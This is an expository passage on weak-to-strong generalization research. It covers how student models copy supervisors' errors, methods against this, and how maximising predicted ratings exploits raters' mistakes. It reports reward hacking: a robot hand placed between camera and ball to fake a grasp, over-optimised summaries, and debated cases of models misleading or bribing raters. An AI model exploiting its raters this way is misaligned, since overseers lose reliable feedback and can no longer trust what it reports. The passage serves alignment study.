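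Another commenter objected that the student would have made some of these errors even with perfect labels. Some questions are hard for every model, and models of the same family may share weaknesses. For instance, a student and supervisor of about the same size give very similar answers, but training on correct labels would hardly have changed the student's accuracy, so almost none of its errors can be due to copying.

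The published recovery rates allow a rough correction. In the estimate, the student is right on 66% of questions, 6 points more than its supervisor. The largest student, when trained by the smallest supervisor, typically recovered about 25% of the gap between that supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. If the 6 points are a quarter of the gap, a student trained on correct labels would be right on 84% of questions, so the flawed labels would add 18 points of error, not 28. This figure depends heavily on the share recovered: it is 24 points if the student recovered a fifth of the gap and 6 if it recovered half. The estimate is therefore too rough to show that copying caused most of the errors, although copying was probably a large part of the problem where supervisors were weakest.

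The commenters also disagreed about the effect of student size. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although larger models have more capacity to fit them. One commenter took this as evidence against the worry that more capable models learn more of their supervisors' predictable errors. But larger students also make fewer errors of their own, which lowers their agreement with the supervisors' errors even if they copy just as much. Separating the two effects would require comparing each student, question by question, with a copy trained on correct labels.

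### Errors that are easy to predict

A student model may copy errors more often when it can predict them more easily. Small language models make mistakes because they lack ability, and those mistakes may be irregular and hard for a larger model to fit. Human mistakes could be easier to predict for a model trained on a huge amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues name this difference as a main reason their experiments may be too optimistic.

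They tested it in an appendix, using linear classifiers that answered science questions from a language model's internal features. The supervisors used only some of the features, while the students could use more. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the additional features. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of error:

| Supervisor's errors | Result |
| --- | --- |
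| Fully predictable from the student's features | Student hardly better than its supervisor |
| Random, at the same rate | Student much better than its labels |
| Predictable errors of a 300-feature supervisor, plus random ones | Student about as good as that supervisor without the random errors |

In the mixed case, the student removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. The most direct evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about prediction is the comparison between the fully predictable errors and the purely random ones, because both sets of labels had the same error rate and differed only in whether the student could predict the errors.

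Burns and colleagues then returned to fine-tuning language models and again changed which labels were wrong while keeping the error rate the same. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random errors, the students often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme test added a sentence to each question, giving the supervisor's answer and asking for the student's opinion. Copying the supervisor then required no knowledge of the subject. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, so the students did almost no better than their supervisors.

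These tests show that students copy errors when copying is easy, but the researchers made it easy on purpose. The experiments don't measure how well a capable model can predict the mistakes of human raters. Burns and colleagues propose testing this by having children of about eight or nine label data for a strong model.

### Training students to disagree

Remedies for random label noise did little to help with a weak model's errors. Burns and colleagues tried a noise-tolerant loss function and found no improvement over cross-entropy. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students worse at copying them but didn't raise final accuracy. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

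A more successful method mixes the supervisor's probabilities with the student's own answer. The target for each example is

(1 − α)·(supervisor's probabilities) + α·(student's current answer, as a hard label)

where α rises from zero to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training. Suppose a supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.7, but the student favours "false". At α = 0.75, the target for "true" is 0.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.18, so training now strengthens the student's answer instead of the supervisor's.

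With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer errors, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. When the two models were close in size, the method helped little or made results worse. Of the modifications EleutherAI tried, only a similar loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

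The confidence loss is a form of relabelling and has the same weakness as the methods described earlier. If the student already shares the supervisor's mistake, both parts of the target favour the wrong answer. When Burns and colleagues stated the supervisor's answer in the question, the share recovered with the confidence loss fell from about 80% to 5% on average, though results varied widely between tasks.

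### When a student can't copy without cost

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes two ways a student can improve on the labels it is trained to match. It can correct wrong labels, and it can learn to answer examples that the teacher was too unsure to label. According to the paper, correction happens when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors.

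For example, suppose a teacher misreads some 1s with a long upstroke as 7s, and each of those images closely resembles several correctly labelled 1s. A student that gives similar images similar answers can't reproduce the mistake without also getting the correctly labelled images wrong, so its training loss is lower if it answers "1" for the whole group. If the teacher instead misreads every 1 with a long upstroke, most of those images resemble others with the same wrong label. The student can then learn the mistake while getting few correctly labelled images wrong.

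For models that predict a number, the possible improvement has a simple formula. Take all the prediction rules that the student could learn, and suppose that the average of any two of them is also one it could learn. Suppose also that the correct rule is among them. If the student ends up with the rule closest to the teacher's predictions, measured by squared error, then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

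If the teacher's average squared error is 0.10 and the two models' average squared disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. But if the student is flexible enough to match the teacher everywhere, their disagreement is zero and the formula guarantees no improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to models that output probabilities. It also concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's labels.

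Prior knowledge helps in the language tasks, but it isn't always necessary. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the second layer learns. The teacher has few units and the student has many. Neither has seen any other data, yet the student can outperform the teacher after training only on the teacher's labels. Medvedev and colleagues connect the improvement to stopping training early and prove limits on how large it can be.

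The theory therefore leaves open whether capable models will copy human errors, which depends on whether they can fit those errors without giving worse answers elsewhere. A flexible model could do so when the bias is tied to an easily recognised feature, such as an answer's length.

### One supervisor or many

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, each student had a single supervisor, so a weakness of that supervisor could affect every label. Companies that collect human feedback use many raters, who don't all make the same errors.

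Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in chess that a model can benefit when the players it learns from make different errors. They trained language models to predict moves in games between players rated at most 1000 or at most 1300. When the models sampled their moves at a low temperature, they played at about 1500, better than any player whose games they had learned from. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

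At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks its most probable move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. The other 60% might split evenly among six bad moves, 10% each, or might all choose the same bad move. The table shows how often a model that has learned these frequencies finds the best move.

| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Everyone else falls for one trap |
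| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |

Lowering the temperature averages out mistakes that differ between players and amplifies a mistake that most of them share. Raters also make both kinds of mistake. Tiredness and haste probably cause scattered errors, as one participant in the discussion of weak supervision suggested, while flattery and manipulation push errors in a particular direction. Hiring more raters reduces the influence of scattered errors but doesn't correct a preference that most raters share.

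The chess experiment therefore counts against the claim that a model can never surpass the people it learns from. Yudkowsky makes a narrower argument, about errors that many raters make in the same way.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Students often learn the task before they learn their supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the training examples once. The student was learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising them in the usual sense, since it had not yet seen any example twice.

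Stopping training at the best moment avoids this decline. On the language tasks, it raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Compared with stopping when agreement with new weak labels was highest, it raised the share by about 10 points. On human preferences, the gain was about 5 points. But Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to find the best moment, so they call this cheating.

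One commenter on Davis's dialogue argued that, with careful early stopping, a student need never get worse at most tasks as it becomes more capable. Developers could find the right stopping point by studying how it changes with model size and by testing on similar tasks with good labels. The commenter assumed that raters judge how the model works as well as its results, and that the model isn't trying to perform badly. They also expected performance to level off, because developers would have to stop training before a very capable model had learned everything useful from the labels.

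The argument depends on how quickly students learn the task compared with the errors. The same commenter acknowledged that if larger models learn the errors faster but the task not much faster, even stopping training at the best point could give worse results. The results of Burns and colleagues are consistent with both possibilities, since larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on chess.

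A plateau would be a problem for anyone who wants the full ability of a more capable model, but it isn't the disaster that Yudkowsky predicts. The commenter was more concerned about feedback based only on results. A model trained this way might appear to keep improving while occasionally doing something very harmful that raters missed.

### Predicting ratings and maximising them

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns models that predict labels. Yudkowsky's argument also requires a system that searches for highly rated answers, and that search can turn a rare error into a common one.

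Suppose 1% of the answers a language model might write contain a flaw that raters overlook, and that these answers get higher ratings than any sound one. A reward model that predicts the ratings perfectly also scores the flawed answers highest. If the language model writes one answer, there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. If it writes several and the one with the highest predicted rating is kept, the chance rises to about 10% with 10 answers, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. A reward model that predicts ratings more accurately doesn't help, because it also predicts the raters' mistakes more accurately.

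Random errors don't have this effect if the reward model averages them out. If raters usually reject a flawed answer but sometimes approve it by chance, a reward model that has learned the average rating will give it a low score. Whether errors are random or systematic therefore matters even more for maximising ratings than for predicting them.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts on video. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. Training reinforced the movements people approved of, so the robot came to exploit their error without anyone showing it how.

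Maximising predicted ratings can also exploit errors that no rater made. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained language models to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. As they let the models move further from their starting point, the predicted ratings kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained repeated question marks and the phrase "pls halp". People disliked these summaries, so the reward model had predicted their ratings wrongly. The experiment shows that maximising an imperfect prediction can do harm, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns accurate predictions of raters' mistaken judgements.

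In the comments, Davis continued to argue Simplicia's side, saying that the robot learned everything from the ratings, whereas a language model learns most of its abilities by predicting text and later training changes it only a little. Developers can penalise large changes, which worked in the summary experiment as long as the models stayed close to their starting point. On this view, a model learns to reason as people do and needn't learn to reason about how to please its raters.

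The reply on Doomimir's behalf was that a model trained on the whole internet has already learned how people make mistakes, so a small change may be enough for it to exploit them. Suppose a picture contains the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A model that recognises apples would be unaffected by the offer, but one that predicts raters' answers might output "apple". The two models give the same labels on ordinary pictures, so the training data may not determine which one training produces.

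Simplicia's side also pointed out that GPT-4 could describe how to bribe or threaten a rater but didn't try either. Doomimir's side replied that bribes and threats from a chatbot are poor ways to get high ratings, and that misleading a rater works better. The absence of bribes and threats is therefore weak evidence about less obvious tactics. The commenter arguing for Doomimir had also heard from people in the field that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more often, but gave no data.

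Burns and colleagues didn't test this part of the argument, since they measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences and left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. They list as an open problem whether a reward model trained by a weak supervisor would stay reliable once another model was trained to maximise its scores. Their experiments are even further from testing the claim that perfect maximisation would be fatal, because that depends on what a much more capable system could do to obtain high ratings.
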